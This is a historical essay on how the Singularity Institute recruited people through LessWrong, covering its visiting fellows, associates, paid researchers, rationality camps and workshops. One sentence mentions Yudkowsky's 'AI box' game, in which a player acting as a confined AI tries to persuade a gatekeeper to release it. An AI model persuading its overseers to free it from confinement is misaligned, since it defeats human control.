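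Steven, who posted as steven0461, had also doubted that he could contribute. He had been an intern that summer and was back as a volunteer, mostly writing, including work on academic papers. He found that talking to people immersed in these ideas taught and motivated him much more than following the ideas online. He also praised the house's library, which he thought Salamon should have mentioned. A reader asked for its catalogue, and a fellow who signed as "House Librarian" posted a spreadsheet.

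Some fellows mainly kept the institute running. Kaj Sotala, who arrived in April 2010, wrote a public diary of his stay under the name xuenay. In *Travel diary, days 38-47*, he interviewed Blume, who had been in the first summer group and was still around. When Sotala arrived, Blume was interning at a startup and looking after the institute's computer systems. Salamon had this sort of work in mind when she asked for people who could do mundane things reliably, and the institute might otherwise have had to pay for it.

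Sotala's job was less predictable. Yudkowsky was writing his book on rationality very slowly without the constant feedback he had got from blogging, so he came to the house one Monday to see whether he would write more with people watching and commenting. At the end of the visit he asked Sotala to come to his place that Wednesday, and with Sotala there he wrote more words than on any previous day of work on the book. Sotala did not know why Yudkowsky had picked him, but he went back on Friday and agreed to return the following week. Keeping Yudkowsky at work may have been as valuable as anything else a fellow did that spring, though it would be hard to list as an achievement.

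By early 2011 the fellows' work was more theoretical. They were trying to model what it would mean for an AI to be friendly, and to formalise and revise updateless decision theory. In that theory, an agent follows the plan that would have looked best before it knew which situation it would face, rather than choosing afresh each time it learns something. The fellows were also studying ways to increase human intelligence, and the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why people see no sign of other civilisations in such a large and old universe. One possible explanation is that something usually stops civilisations from spreading between the stars, in which case it may stop humanity too.

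The fellows who wrote about their stays were happy with them. One, who spent a month with the institute one summer, wrote a question-and-answer post, *sing faq*, which begins by asking whether he liked it and answers yes. Another member of the 2009 group said he had come away really understanding the field of existential risk instead of guessing. These accounts are good evidence that some people enjoyed themselves and learned a lot, but they are a poor guide to the average stay. Several come from the institute's own recruiting threads, where someone who had wasted a summer had little reason to comment. Jonsson was writing from inside the house, and Steven was still a volunteer when he wrote.

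### The end of the program

The institute gave up the Santa Clara house around the end of 2010. A reader who was going to be in San Francisco that January had heard that the house was moving to Berkeley, and asked for the address in a LessWrong post, *Where in the world is the SIAI house?*. One commenter understood that the fellows were in temporary quarters until the institute found somewhere permanent.

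In a comment on Karnofsky's notes, Murray wrote that the program's "current incarnation" would finish at the end of March 2011. A summer rationality camp would follow in June.

The staff had told Karnofsky that the program served many purposes but was mostly a way to bring in interesting people for a few months, and that it had almost paid for itself in donations. At $15,000 a month from June 2009 to March 2011, the program would have cost $330,000. It probably cost less, since some months would have been quieter and the early fellows were cheaper, but even $165,000 would be a large sum for a group of mostly students and young programmers to give.

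The claim is easier to believe if one or two rich people gave generously after a visit, or if the staff counted donors who gave because they liked the program. Brandon Reinhart, who examined the accounts in 2011, had first pledged money after reading about the fellows and the camps. But some fellows would surely have donated without visiting, and the staff were talking to a charity evaluator they wanted to impress. The fellows also did useful work, so the program could have been worthwhile even if it brought in no donations.

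Some individual visits seem to have continued after March. Muehlhauser moved to the Bay Area in April 2011 and describes himself then as both an intern and a visiting fellow. Murray resigned at the end of that summer to start a business related to his interest in making people more effective. At about the same time, the institute hired Muehlhauser, Helm and Shulman, all of whom had first volunteered for it.

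In his video, made soon after he became executive director that November, Muehlhauser repeated Salamon's old advice to let the institute be the one to say no. But he now wanted researchers rather than interesting people to come and live in a house. He estimated that the ideas for 30 to 40 papers already existed in blog posts, emails and people's heads, and that somebody only had to write them up. Writing such papers had been on the project list since Salamon's first call, so after two years of visiting fellows the institute had far more ideas than finished papers.

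## Research associates, paid work, camps and workshops

The institute needed people to write up its backlog of ideas but had too little money to hire many researchers, so it began to look for people who would work for little or no pay, often from home. Muehlhauser graded the results a year later in *Revisiting SI's 2011 strategic plan* (2012). The plan had listed several ways to find researchers, but he thought the only one worth trying on the institute's budget was to recruit more research associates and hire more researchers. Since August 2011, the institute had added half a dozen associates and hired nearly a dozen people to do research remotely.

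### Research associates

Research associates were outside researchers who worked on Friendly AI without a salary from the institute. The program was running by July 2011, when *Announcing the $125,000 Summer Singularity Challenge* listed it among the institute's recent achievements. Associates could get help with things like travel to conferences where they presented relevant academic work. A LessWrong reader asked whether associates had enough support to do research full time. The answer was no, because the institute couldn't afford it, but the program let it support some extra research "with almost no increase in our funding levels".

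Most of the Singularity Institute's research associates had other means of support. Of the four new associates it announced in December 2012, Mihaly Barasz worked at Google, Benja Fallenstein was studying mathematics at the University of Vienna, and Bill Hibbard was an emeritus scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison. The fourth, Marcello Herreshoff, had worked with the institute on and off since 2007. If a conference trip cost $1,500, sending an associate to one cost as much as housing and feeding a visiting fellow for six weeks. But associates with jobs or degrees to finish could do the work only in their spare time, and the institute had little control over people it wasn't paying.

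The institute seems to have chosen associates for work they had already done. Vladimir Slepnev, an associate by July 2012, had been making progress on the kind of decision theory that LessWrong users discussed, and was writing a paper about one of his results. Fallenstein had written on the forum about logical uncertainty, the problem of assigning probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has proved or disproved. Hibbard had recently won the institute's $1,000 prize for a paper on avoiding unintended behaviour in AI. Someone without academic publications could evidently demonstrate their ability with a few good LessWrong posts.

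Readers discussing the program also argued about secrecy. One accepted that publishing research on Friendly AI had its dangers, but said that secrecy would guarantee failure if the problem was too hard for the institute's own people to solve in time. Judging by their output over ten years, this reader thought it was. A handful of part-time associates would have made little difference.

### Remote researchers

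Muehlhauser also used LessWrong to advertise for paid researchers who would search the academic literature, look for weaknesses in the studies and summarise the results. The subjects were mostly in psychology, such as how people learn and how they can correct their biases, but also included computer science, technological forecasting and existential risk. Pay started at $14 an hour and would rise if the work was good. Applicants had to be available for at least 20 hours a week but could choose their hours, and their age and credentials did not matter. Muehlhauser named the essays of gwern, the user who had encouraged readers to investigate charities, as close to the best he could hope for, though most of the work needed less skill.

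He explained that he was advertising on LessWrong because the institute needed people with "some measure of genuine curiosity". One user replied that every post should have a line like that, and another suggested it was worth an extra 30% in karma. Advertising there also let him read what an applicant had written on the forum before deciding whether to hire them.

But he didn't rely on that. The first applicants had to write a literature review on what was known about changing habits and how it should affect the institute's teaching of rationality. They had to include citations and key quotations, and point out badly designed studies. This was a good test in that it was a sample of the job, but it was a lot to ask. If a decent review took ten hours, an applicant would be doing $140 worth of work, at the starting rate, for a chance of a part-time job. Capable people with little free time had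 good reason to give up.

Muehlhauser came to think the test had screened out too many of them. He posted a second advertisement with a shorter task and invited people he had already rejected to try again. He was still accepting applications in December 2012. Salamon had made it much easier to approach the institute about a visiting fellowship, since people could start with a quick email, but she then had to work out who was good.

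The researchers tracked their own hours. Muehlhauser could open the online document each person worked in, and would ask questions if someone logged two hours and the document had not changed. One researcher had an agreement that let him publish most of his work elsewhere, as long as it was good, it contained nothing private and the institute did not have to pay for the extra time. He had released anonymised scores from an experiment on the applications.

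A researcher working 20 hours a week at $14 an hour would cost $14,560 a year. Eleven would cost about $160,000, slightly less than a year of the visiting fellows program at its early 2011 rate of $15,000 a month. The actual cost could have been higher, because a few researchers worked full time, or lower, because others may not have stayed long. Money was tight enough for small sums to matter. A $46,000 pledge that one donor never paid, despite repeated reminders, would have covered three researchers for a year at the minimum hours.

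Kaj Sotala, the former visiting fellow who was now a full-time researcher, wrote a paper with Stuart Armstrong of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute on predictions about when AI would arrive. They used a database of 257 predictions about AI that Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter, two other researchers for the Singularity Institute, had built by searching the literature. Muehlhauser had advertised for this kind of patient searching, and it led to a publishable result. Sotala and Armstrong counted 95 of the predictions as being about timing. Many of these put human-level AI 15 to 25 years away, whether they were made in the 1950s or the 2000s, and the experts' predictions looked much like everyone else's.

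### Other jobs and volunteers

In *Call for Volunteers*, probably from late 2010, the visiting fellows program looked for rationalists who could teach its members house repairs, car maintenance, stage magic, acting, dance or martial arts. Practical work was supposed to make the fellows pay attention to how things really are. Acting and movement were supposed to make them more aware of their emotions, and so better at noticing when they were arguing for what they wanted to believe. The institute also had a more immediate need for repair skills, because it was trying to buy a house in Berkeley that needed fixing up.

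Those who replied included an electrician in Seattle, a homeowner in Alaska and an aikido student in New Jersey. A man near Boston offered woodturning, blacksmithing and shooting, and another user declared that the institute's militia had been born. An international forum was good for finding unusual skills such as blacksmithing, but poor for finding someone local who could inspect a roof.

The same post advertised jobs for web developers, designers and salespeople at MetaSpring, a marketing company. The hires would not have worked for the institute, but its friend John Ku had negotiated a donation to it of 20% of MetaSpring's stock. According to a later comment, evidently by Ku, he gave up all of the equity within months in exchange for a computer and a waived fee. The institute presumably got little or nothing from the stock, although Ku helped to back its matching drive in the summer of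 2011.

During that drive, Yudkowsky asked readers to fund a job for Muehlhauser. *Help Fund Lukeprog at SIAI* (2011) described his work as a visiting fellow, including articles, a website and teaching, and asked donors who wanted him on the staff to write something like "Yay for Luke!" on their cheques. The drive had by then reached only $31,000 of its $125,000 cap. One reader gave $10,000, another pledged $1,000 a month, and others announced gifts of $2,000 and $1,000. Readers had seen months of Muehlhauser's posts and were well placed to judge him, but it was harder for them to tell whether their gifts affected his hiring, since the institute might have hired him anyway.

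Muehlhauser later advertised openings more regularly. By July 2012 he was interviewing bookkeepers and had put a best-selling science writer on retainer to work on Yudkowsky's unfinished rationality books. The institute also looked for an executive assistant that year. Muehlhauser estimated that volunteers were doing two to five times as much work a month as in the past few years. Ethan Dickinson, a volunteer who had become interested in rationality through Yudkowsky's Harry Potter story, transcribed videos of the 2012 Summit. The *Timeline of Center for Applied Rationality* lists a March 2012 announcement of prizes for readers who invented exercises to teach thinking skills.

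### The camps of 2011

In the summer of 2011 the institute tried a residential course in place of its usual program for visiting fellows. *Rationality Boot Camp* (2011) promised ten weeks of training in mental skills, from betting at the right odds to mindfulness meditation. Participants would also try "Rejection Therapy", which meant making requests they knew people would refuse. Applicants had interviews over Skype. John Faben, a participant, began a blog with *The first four days* (2011). Going by his dates, classes started on 8 June. Yudkowsky later called it a nine-week camp, so it probably ended around the second week of August.

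Salamon used a free week at the start of the house rental for a shorter camp. In late April she announced it for 28 May to 4 June, in *Mini-camp on Rationality, Awesomeness, and Existential Risk*. One reader who couldn't make plans that quickly asked for six months' notice next time. The institute paid for room, board and teaching, and participants paid for their own travel unless they won one of a few scholarships. Salamon taught the camp with Muehlhauser and Divia Melwani.

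The camp was partly a way to meet people. Readers who came would get "an inside look at the Singularity Institute", and Salamon especially recommended it to anyone working out how to reduce existential risk, because they could meet potential colleagues. She mostly wanted people who had never stayed with the institute, so that it would get to know more people. After two rounds of screening, she accepted the 25 applicants she most wanted and wished she had room for others. Impressive accomplishments helped, which put younger applicants at a disadvantage.

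According to one participant, very few people at the camp were strongly focused on existential risk, and many were sceptical of it. Some had come out of curiosity after reading the Harry Potter story. Salamon said that the camp could not have happened without Muehlhauser, one of its instructors, and that his work on it, together with his other achievements, had convinced her that the institute should hire him.

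### Evidence for a "wildly successful" camp

In its July 2011 appeal for donations, the institute called the minicamp "wildly successful". The LessWrong user SilasBarta asked what the minicamp had done to earn that description. His question was for a while the top comment in the donation thread, but he got a proper answer only after he raised it again under Yudkowsky's appeal for Muehlhauser. Muehlhauser did not remember seeing the earlier requests.

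Salamon replied with results from an anonymous survey on the last day of the camp. She reprinted most of them the next year in *Minicamps on Rationality and Awesomeness* (2012). ("Epistemic rationality" means skill at forming accurate beliefs.)

| Question, answered from 0 to 10 | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Are you glad you came? | 10 | 9.3 |
| Did you like spending time with the other participants? | 9 | 8.8 |
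| Are you more motivated to modify your emotions and dispositions? | 9 | 8.3 |
| Are you more motivated to learn epistemic rationality? | 8.5 | 8.1 |
| Have you gained social skills? | 7.5 | 7.2 |
| Will your life go significantly differently? | 7.5 | 6.9 |
| Has your epistemic rationality improved? | 7 | 6.9 |
| Are you more skilled at modifying your emotions and dispositions? | 7 | 6.3 |

Participants clearly enjoyed the camp. They gave lower scores for what they had learned, and even those scores are hard to interpret. The scale didn't let them report that the camp had made them worse at something, and nobody can measure their own rationality by briefly looking inward at the end of an exciting week. One commenter suspected that participants might have mistaken the pleasure of being around impressive people for becoming impressive themselves. A former visiting fellow had expected a stay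 with the institute to change their life, but most of the effects had faded within months.

Some reports were concrete. One participant had started negotiating over prices and saved more than $1,000 that summer, was earning more than before, and had decided to finish school early after doing the sort of rough calculation the camp taught. These are real benefits if the camp caused them, but the people who volunteer such reports are usually those with good results.

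Salamon planned a better test of the camp's effect on people's lives. After a year, she would repeat a long survey about income, happiness, anxiety and relationships. Applicants who had passed the first round of screening but not the last had already answered the same questions as a comparison group.

Readers pointed out that this was not a proper control group. If the organisers picked the most promising applicants, those people would probably do better over the next year with or without a camp. Salamon agreed that random selection would have been better, but she had wanted the strongest 25 for the first attempt. She had also marked the rejected applicants who came closest to getting in. Comparing them with the participants would reduce the problem but leave very few people to compare.

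The groups were also small. Suppose there were 25 people in each, and yearly changes in income had a standard deviation of $20,000. The difference between the two averages would then have a standard error of $20,000 × √(2/25), or about $5,700. The camp would have to raise average income by roughly $11,000, a large effect for one week, before the difference stood out clearly from chance.

When readers asked Salamon what she meant by "success", she said she had used the word as one might for a good party or conference. She did not claim that the camp had definitely turned anyone into an expert rationalist. Her explanation was a fair reading of the survey, but donors who saw "wildly successful" in a list of achievements could easily have thought it meant more.

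By the spring of 2012 nobody had begun the minicamp follow-up, and the institute seems never to have published one. A participant had volunteered to survey the people from the longer camp, which Yudkowsky considered less of a success. Another participant suggested it had gone less well because only people with a whole summer free could attend, so they were younger and more often students, and because living in a crowded house stopped being fun after a few weeks. A critic replied that this might explain why they enjoyed it less, but not why they would learn less from many more hours of teaching. If the camp's reputation rested on how much people had enjoyed it, the organisers still didn't know which format taught more.

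The organisers repeated the shorter format in 2012, with two three-day camps and one of eight days, as rationality training moved to the organisation that became CFAR. Participants now paid $650 or $1,500. A reader asked about the costs, to be sure the camps were not a fundraiser for the institute. Lodging and meals cost about $115 a night per person, or $460 for a three-day camp, which lasted four nights. About five staff members spent more than a month preparing for each camp, and most earned $3,000 a month. With 25 participants, their pay would add at least $600 per person, so each $650 place would lose the organisers around $410. They still saw the camps as a way to recruit, and told readers that they hoped to find teachers and curriculum designers among the participants.

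They were also more open to criticism this time. When another reader asked for negative comments, an organiser posted the participants' complaints from 2011. For the summer 2012 camps, the organisers randomly admitted some applicants and not others, and surveyed both groups and their friends before the camps and about a year later. This was a much better design than the 2011 comparison. They also interviewed people to assess their reasoning, but dropped this measure because the scoring was unreliable. The results were not published when they were ready, and a CFAR researcher later agreed that they should have been. A LessWrong user who had answered the surveys for comparison said the failure to publish them then made CFAR's later data harder to trust.

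### Mathematics workshops

From 11 to 17 November 2012, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff, Barasz and Paul Christiano worked at the Singularity Institute's Berkeley headquarters on a single mathematical problem related to Friendly AI. According to its December newsletter, the institute mainly wanted to find out how large a research team should be and whether people could make progress on the problem. It thought there was only a small chance of a significant result in such a short time.

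The participants believed they had got one, and estimated that it would be worth one to three papers if published. That would be a lot for four weeks of combined work, given that the institute had counted seven research papers in the year and a half before July 2011. But the estimate was their own, and outsiders could not yet check it.

Choosing people for a workshop like this was different from choosing visiting fellows. Salamon could find a use for almost any ability once a fellow arrived, but the workshop had one problem, four people and seven days, so somebody who couldn't follow the mathematics would have taken up a quarter of the places. The institute needed people who had already shown their ability. Herreshoff had twice been a finalist in a national computing contest for school students, presented an original result in combinatorics while still at school, and won two honourable mentions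 in the Putnam, a university mathematics competition. Barasz had a master's degree in mathematics with highest honours. The institute had made both of them research associates by December.

Muehlhauser told supporters that the community now had enough qualified researchers for the institute to hire, if it could afford them. More workshops followed in 2013. They suited people with a strong mathematical record, but a useful generalist like Henrik Jonsson, a 2009 fellow, would have had little chance of an invitation.

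## How many readers went on to join

The institute seems never to have published the share of LessWrong readers who went on to visit it, take a title from it or work for it. Going by scattered figures, between 50 and 80 people probably stayed as visiting fellows, and about ten readers had found paid work with the institute by the end of 2012. No reader became a full-time Friendly AI researcher there until 2014.

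### Counting the people who joined

Only the first group's size is firmly known. Salamon said it had 15 fellows and called them all "Less Wrongers". After that summer, fellows came and went at different times. The early 2011 budget could have supported five to eight at a time. If that many lived with the institute from December 2009 to March 2011, and each stayed for two to two and a half months, another 32 to 64 people would have visited. Adding the first 15 and rounding gives the estimate of 50 to 80.

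The institute named at least ten new research associates between August 2011 and December 2012. An estimated two to eight of these ten came through LessWrong. The lower figure counts Vladimir Slepnev and Benja Fallenstein, who had done relevant work on the forum. The upper figure excludes only Bill Hibbard, an established academic, and Marcello Herreshoff, who had worked with the institute since 2007.

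The institute hired "nearly a dozen" remote researchers in the year to July 2012. If that means 11, adding Luke Muehlhauser and Louie Helm gives 13. Muehlhauser advertised the remote jobs on LessWrong, but some applicants may have heard about them from friends. If only half the remote researchers were readers, the total is about eight. LessWrong had about 1,390 accounts with ten or more comments in 2012, so between about one in 170 and one in 110 active users got paid work.

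The table repeats this calculation for other starting groups and other definitions of joining. All the counts of joiners are estimates except the count of two researchers in the last column.

| Starting group | Stayed as a fellow (50–80) | Became an associate (2–8) | Got paid work (8–13) | Full-time Friendly AI research (2, in 2014) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 monthly visitors, 2011 | 0.05–0.08% | 0.002–0.008% | 0.008–0.013% | 0.002% |
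| 1,390 accounts with ten or more comments, 2012 | 3.6–5.8% | 0.1–0.6% | 0.6–0.9% | 0.1% |
| 961 people who answered the 2012 survey's question about gifts | 5.2–8.3% | 0.2–0.8% | 0.8–1.4% | 0.2% |
| 50–80 visiting fellows (estimate) | — | — | 4–6% (3 people) | None known |

The highest rate is about 4,000 times the lowest, although both are based on the same few dozen people. The rates for monthly visitors are too high, because the fellows arrived over nearly two years, and many more than 100,000 people must have visited the site in that time. Accounts with ten comments are a better starting group, since someone who read one essay and left was unlikely to move to California. This section uses them in place of registered users, many of whom never wrote anything.

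The share of applicants who joined is mostly guesswork. Nineteen people emailed within about two days of the December 2009 call, but nobody recorded how many got a place. If the institute accepted one applicant in three, and later hired 4–6% of its fellows, it would have gained one employee for every 50 to 80 applications. Applicants could also wait months to visit. One commenter on *Be a Visiting Fellow at the Singularity Institute* had applied early in 2010 and expected to arrive that September or October.

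### How staff and associates arrived

Several people who worked for the institute in these years had found it before LessWrong existed. According to *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, Michael Anissimov became its advocacy director in April 2004. In August 2005 Carl Shulman took part in one of Yudkowsky's "AI box" experiments, a game in which one player acts as a confined AI and tries to persuade the other to let it out. Shulman joined the staff in 2011, so anyone looking only at hiring dates could mistake him for a LessWrong recruit.

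| Likely route | People |
|---|---|
| Involved before LessWrong opened | Michael Vassar, Anna Salamon, Steve Rayhawk, Carl Shulman, Michael Anissimov, Marcello Herreshoff |
| LessWrong | Luke Muehlhauser, Vladimir Slepnev, Benja Fallenstein |
| Active on LessWrong, but first contact unclear | Louie Helm, Kaj Sotala |
| Academic work on AI | Bill Hibbard |
| Unclear | Mihaly Barasz, Peter de Blanc, Jasen Murray, Amy Willey, Alex Vermeer, Jonathan Wang, Brian Potter |

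Shulman and Anissimov were involved before Overcoming Bias began in late 2006, so they more likely came through older mailing lists such as SL4. Herreshoff could have come through Overcoming Bias, which was still new when he started working with the institute in 2007. The route is hardest to establish for people in practical jobs. For example, MIRI dates Vermeer's arrival to 2012 but does not say how he heard of the institute.

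Three of these 19 people probably came to the institute through LessWrong. The number would be 12 if everyone whose first contact is unclear also came through the forum. Slepnev and Fallenstein are among the three because they had done relevant work there, though either could have read Yudkowsky somewhere else first. Muehlhauser is the only one of the 19 with a clear written account of discovering the institute's central idea on LessWrong.

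### What the fellows did next

Three former fellows took paid jobs. Sotala, who visited in 2010, was a full-time researcher by 2012. Helm, who was taking over some of the house's computer systems in the spring of 2010, joined the staff in 2011, as did Muehlhauser.

The known members of the 2009 group mostly kept helping without joining the staff. Steven Kaas, presumably the Steven who posted as steven0461, returned as a volunteer to write papers. Nick Tarleton was at the house again in 2010. Henrik Jonsson and Mike Blume both took software jobs, partly so they could donate.

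Blume told Sotala, who called himself xuenay in his diary, how he had come to the institute. His roommate recommended the web comic *xkcd*, which led him to Reddit, where people were linking to Yudkowsky's essays on Overcoming Bias. Blume was still a Christian and found the essays very uncomfortable to read, but they persuaded him that he had been avoiding a conclusion he had already reached. He began posting on LessWrong when it opened and became one of its more highly ranked authors.

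Salamon and Rayhawk then passed through Santa Barbara, where Blume was studying, and Salamon proposed a LessWrong meetup. The next day she talked to him about existential risk. He recalled her saying that billions of people could die, so a 0.1% chance of preventing it did as much good as certainly saving millions. He took a leave of absence from his physics course and moved to Santa Clara. Her argument resembled the one that the institute's staff disowned when Holden Karnofsky interviewed them in 2011, although 0.1% is much larger than the chances that worried him.

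Blume helped Kaas and Andrew Hay with a paper that first summer, but decided that Kaas and others were much more productive writers. He turned to technical support and set up a private copy of LessWrong where people at the house could discuss their projects. By spring 2010 he was looking for a steady programming job, which he thought would let him pay for food and housing for two or three full-time interns. At the institute's figure of $1,000 a month per fellow, that would be $24,000 to $36,000 a year, enough to cover most of a researcher's salary. He was still giving money in summer 2011, when he helped back the matching drive, but a count of employees would leave him out.

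He also thought the fellows program should be judged more broadly. He thought one of its main purposes was to start a connected community of capable people who would keep working on existential risk. Vassar compared the house to a university, which doesn't expect to employ most of its students. But it was much easier for the institute's donors to check whether it had hired someone than whether a community had become more capable.

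A reader who spent two weeks at the house in 2010 fits Blume's description. He wrote a LessWrong post and a wiki entry there, and left feeling that he was now "in the network". He planned to succeed in the fields he most enjoyed and give some of the money he made to reducing existential risk. Shulman, however, wrote in 2011 that the institute had badly underestimated how hard it would be to get skilled people, through the fellows program or by other means, to make progress on the papers planned for the previous year's fundraising challenge.

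### Three careers

Muehlhauser rose through the institute faster than anyone else. In "My Own Story", a chapter of his online book *Facing the Intelligence Explosion*, he recalls that an interest in rationality led him to LessWrong around mid-2010. There he read a paragraph by the mathematician I. J. Good predicting an intelligence explosion, and thought it followed from things he already believed. He spent a week looking for counterarguments, then a month reading almost everything Yudkowsky had written. He started writing for the forum, applied to be a visiting fellow, left his job in Los Angeles and moved to Berkeley.

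He arrived in April 2011 as an intern. By 15 September MIRI (2011) was introducing him as a new research fellow, and in November he became executive director. He thinks his colleagues trusted him with the job so soon partly because they had seen him admit mistakes and change his mind. He was an unusual reader because he already had an audience. His blog, *Common Sense Atheism*, was one of the most popular about atheism, and some of its readers followed him to LessWrong when he began to write about AI.

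Jonsson's involvement was more typical of what a reader with a job could manage. He spent his holiday as a fellow, then looked for a software job so that he could donate, as he explained in the comments under Salamon's December 2009 call. At $1,000 a month, his five weeks that summer would have cost the institute about $1,200. A single generous gift would have repaid that, but it is unclear how much he eventually gave.

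One fellow who left described a much less happy result. He had studied rationality at the institute for about a year, and came to think he was well ahead of nearly everyone else trying to become more rational. Meanwhile, he lost faith in people's sanity and decided he was basically no longer on humanity's side, although he warned that this was more complicated than it sounded. He later became absorbed in moral philosophy and the theology of Leibniz and Aquinas. His account is brief and partly playful, and he didn't blame the institute. A year at the usual rate would have cost $12,000, so a long stay could be expensive even if it didn't lead to a job. No rejected applicant is known to have given a comparably detailed account.

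### Wei Dai's question

In November 2011 Wei Dai, a LessWrong user with a background in cryptography, asked what all the blogging had achieved. An earlier comment had said that Yudkowsky spent several years on Overcoming Bias, LessWrong and his book partly to recruit a larger research team. Dai wrote that this work had apparently not produced "even a single full-time FAI [Friendly AI] researcher" for the institute. He added that a few people were almost certainly doing more and better research on the subject than they would have without the Sequences.

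Dai asked whether this result had met the institute's original expectations. He also asked whether the blogs were about to bring in many more researchers or had already brought in about as many as they could, and what the institute now expected from the book.

Shulman replied that he had noticed more and more very talented people in mathematics and computer science expressing interest or showing real commitment, and that several were taking PhDs in AI. But the institute hadn't had much of a core team or research program for them to join. He said Yudkowsky planned to return to AI full time after finishing his book, and that the institute would then take in more people. (Muehlhauser confirms later in the thread that the reply was Shulman's, when he refers to "the reasons Carl gave above" for an objection in the same series of replies.)

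Shulman was fairly confident that, with abundant funding, he could assemble a team of competent researchers from people he already knew. He meant people with PhDs from the best programs, or with results in mathematics competitions that only one person in 100,000 could match. He was less sure the institute could attract a large share of the world's best talent unless it got much better at recruiting. For comparison, he said the Manhattan Project had employed 21 past or future Nobel laureates.

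Dai noted that Shulman had not answered his questions directly, but took the reply to mean that things were going roughly as expected. He then asked how talented a team would need to be before its attempt to build a Friendly AI did more good than harm. Shulman thought that careful reasoning, good motives and a willingness to abandon an unsafe design mattered more than scientific talent. Dai still worried that a team might prove a design safe and later find a mistake in the proof, as cryptographers often had. If he was right, successful recruiting would not necessarily be a good thing.

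The discussion turned to whether the institute should explain its strategy in public. Muehlhauser expected to learn more from two hours with the researchers Paul Christiano and Nick Bostrom than from four hours writing for passers-by. Dai replied that public discussion of decision theory had created a pool of interested people on LessWrong, some of whom had become research associates. Muehlhauser thought decision theory was a special case, because people could see when they had got a result. By Dai's account, the institute had found some researchers through the forum, but none worked for it full time.

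Dai's standard was narrow, since he was counting only Friendly AI researchers. In the month he counted none, a man who had discovered the institute's ideas on LessWrong became its executive director. But it was fair to ask where the researchers were, because Friendly AI was the research the institute most wanted to do, and Yudkowsky had been writing the blogs partly to find people for it.

They took more than two years to appear. In a talk to local supporters, Muehlhauser announced that Fallenstein and Nate Soares would become full-time Friendly AI researchers, and said MIRI had started building its team in March 2014. If that date is right, Dai's observation was still true at the end of 2013. MIRI (2014) counted four new researchers in March 2014, but the other two, Robby Bensinger and Katja Grace, were part-time.

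Both full-time researchers had attended the institute's workshops. According to MIRI, Fallenstein had attended four and contributed several new results. Soares had studied much of the institute's recommended reading before his first workshop, in December 2013. He was working at Google at the time, and MIRI offered him a job soon after the workshop. A reader later asked him why he had not stayed at Google and donated much of his salary, as Jonsson and Blume had hoped to do.

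Soares, who posted on LessWrong as So8res, was productive in his first year. He reported in *Taking the reins at MIRI* (So8res, 2015) that he had written a dozen papers since joining, half of them as main author. The institute had counted seven research papers in the year and a half before July 2012. The papers may not be comparable, but one suitable recruit could evidently make a large difference to such a small organisation. Soares succeeded Muehlhauser as executive director in June 2015.

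The hires partly support Shulman's answer. Once the institute was ready to start a team, it found two people quickly, so it may have lacked researchers earlier more because it had too few posts and too little money than because it had too few candidates. Fallenstein was already an associate in 2012 and could have been among the people Shulman had in mind. Soares is a less likely example, because he did not attend a workshop until two years after the exchange. Herreshoff fits Shulman's description best, since he had worked with the institute for years, but MIRI (2017) did not announce him as a full-time research fellow until five years after he became an associate. He and Sam Eisenstat, who joined with him, both came from Google.

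Yudkowsky's essays were slow to bring in full-time researchers. He began writing them daily in August 2007, and the two hires came in 2014. Anyone judging the forum in 2011 could not have counted them, though Fallenstein may already have been reading it. When Muehlhauser shared the news of the hires on LessWrong, one reader thought it deserved its own post and joked about having earmarked a $2,000 donation for that purpose.

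### What the count can't settle

Some of these people might have joined without LessWrong. Shulman was already involved by 2005. In *On saving the world*, Soares traces his ambition to events in his youth, so the forum may have influenced how he tried to help more than whether he tried. Nobody has the evidence to say confidently what fraction of the eight to 13 readers in paid work would have found the institute anyway, but if it was half, the forum was responsible for only four to six of them.

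Rejected applicants are also missing from the record. People applied to Salamon by private email, and Muehlhauser turned away an unknown number with his first test for remote researchers. A low number of hires could mean that few capable readers were willing to work for the institute, or that many were willing and it could not afford them. Those explanations would call for opposite remedies, and a list of hires isn't enough to tell which is correct.

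People can also change their minds after the count ends. Jonah Sinick, apparently the critic who advised donors in 2010 to withhold their money, was collaborating with MIRI on a small scale by March 2014. Anyone counting in 2010 would have listed him as a reader the institute had lost.

Most of the known accounts of how readers came to join are their own. Muehlhauser wrote his for a book meant to persuade readers that AI was dangerous, and was not certain when he had found LessWrong. Blume gave his to another fellow while both were living in the institute's house. Neither had much reason to lie, but people who joined for duller reasons were probably less likely to write about it.

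Even an accurate account of how someone joined may include several routes. Blume discovered Yudkowsky through Reddit, read him on Overcoming Bias, began posting on LessWrong and moved to Santa Clara after a conversation with Salamon. He would count as an Overcoming Bias recruit if classified by where he first read Yudkowsky, but Salamon might reasonably have said that she recruited him.

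## Was LessWrong the institute's pipeline?

Calling LessWrong the institute's pipeline could mean that Yudkowsky designed the forum to bring in staff and donors, that it did bring them in, or that the institute controlled the forum to keep them coming. Any of these can be true without the others. A charity might set up a recruiting channel that hardly anyone uses, or get many of its staff and donors from a forum it doesn't control.

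### Yudkowsky's stated purposes

The claim about design is the easiest to check because Yudkowsky wrote about his motives before the forum opened. When he announced the moratorium on AI topics in February 2009, he told Overcoming Bias readers that he had many ulterior motives for writing there and starting LessWrong. One of the simpler ones was to produce rationalists "and then, try to recruit some of them". He had spent years trying to launch a movement directly around the singularity, but it hadn't caught on.

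Yudkowsky thought the plan to recruit people through LessWrong would fail unless he also cared about rationality for its own sake. He believed that a writer who kept returning to his cause would write badly about rationality, and that he had to be willing to let many of the people he taught go elsewhere. He wanted Friendly AI to be one of several causes that LessWrong users sometimes discussed. He expected that to be enough to recruit a fraction of them, and thought anything more would "poison the community". He expected users to downvote supporters of any cause who kept steering conversations towards it.

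Yudkowsky also wanted to give supporters something to do. Outsiders can rarely help with research, but they can promote rationality by holding events, starting a magazine or handing out flyers. He gave the example of a lawyer who spends an hour in a soup kitchen. The kitchen would gain more from an hour of legal fees, but a lawyer who turns up in person is more likely to donate a substantial sum later. Believing that their flyers might also help to build a Friendly AI should in theory have made people keener to hand them out, but Yudkowsky thought it made them less keen, because the preliminary work seemed dull beside such a grand goal.

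He developed the plan later that year in *Rationality: Common Interest of Many Causes* (2009). He wrote that it was a "not-so-hidden agenda" of LessWrong that many causes, such as atheism and the legalisation of marijuana, benefit from the spread of rationality. He called the institute an unusually extreme case, since it had been bogged down for years before he gave up and turned to creating rationalists. He accepted that some of them wouldn't care about his project, and warned that trying to capture all the value he created could backfire.

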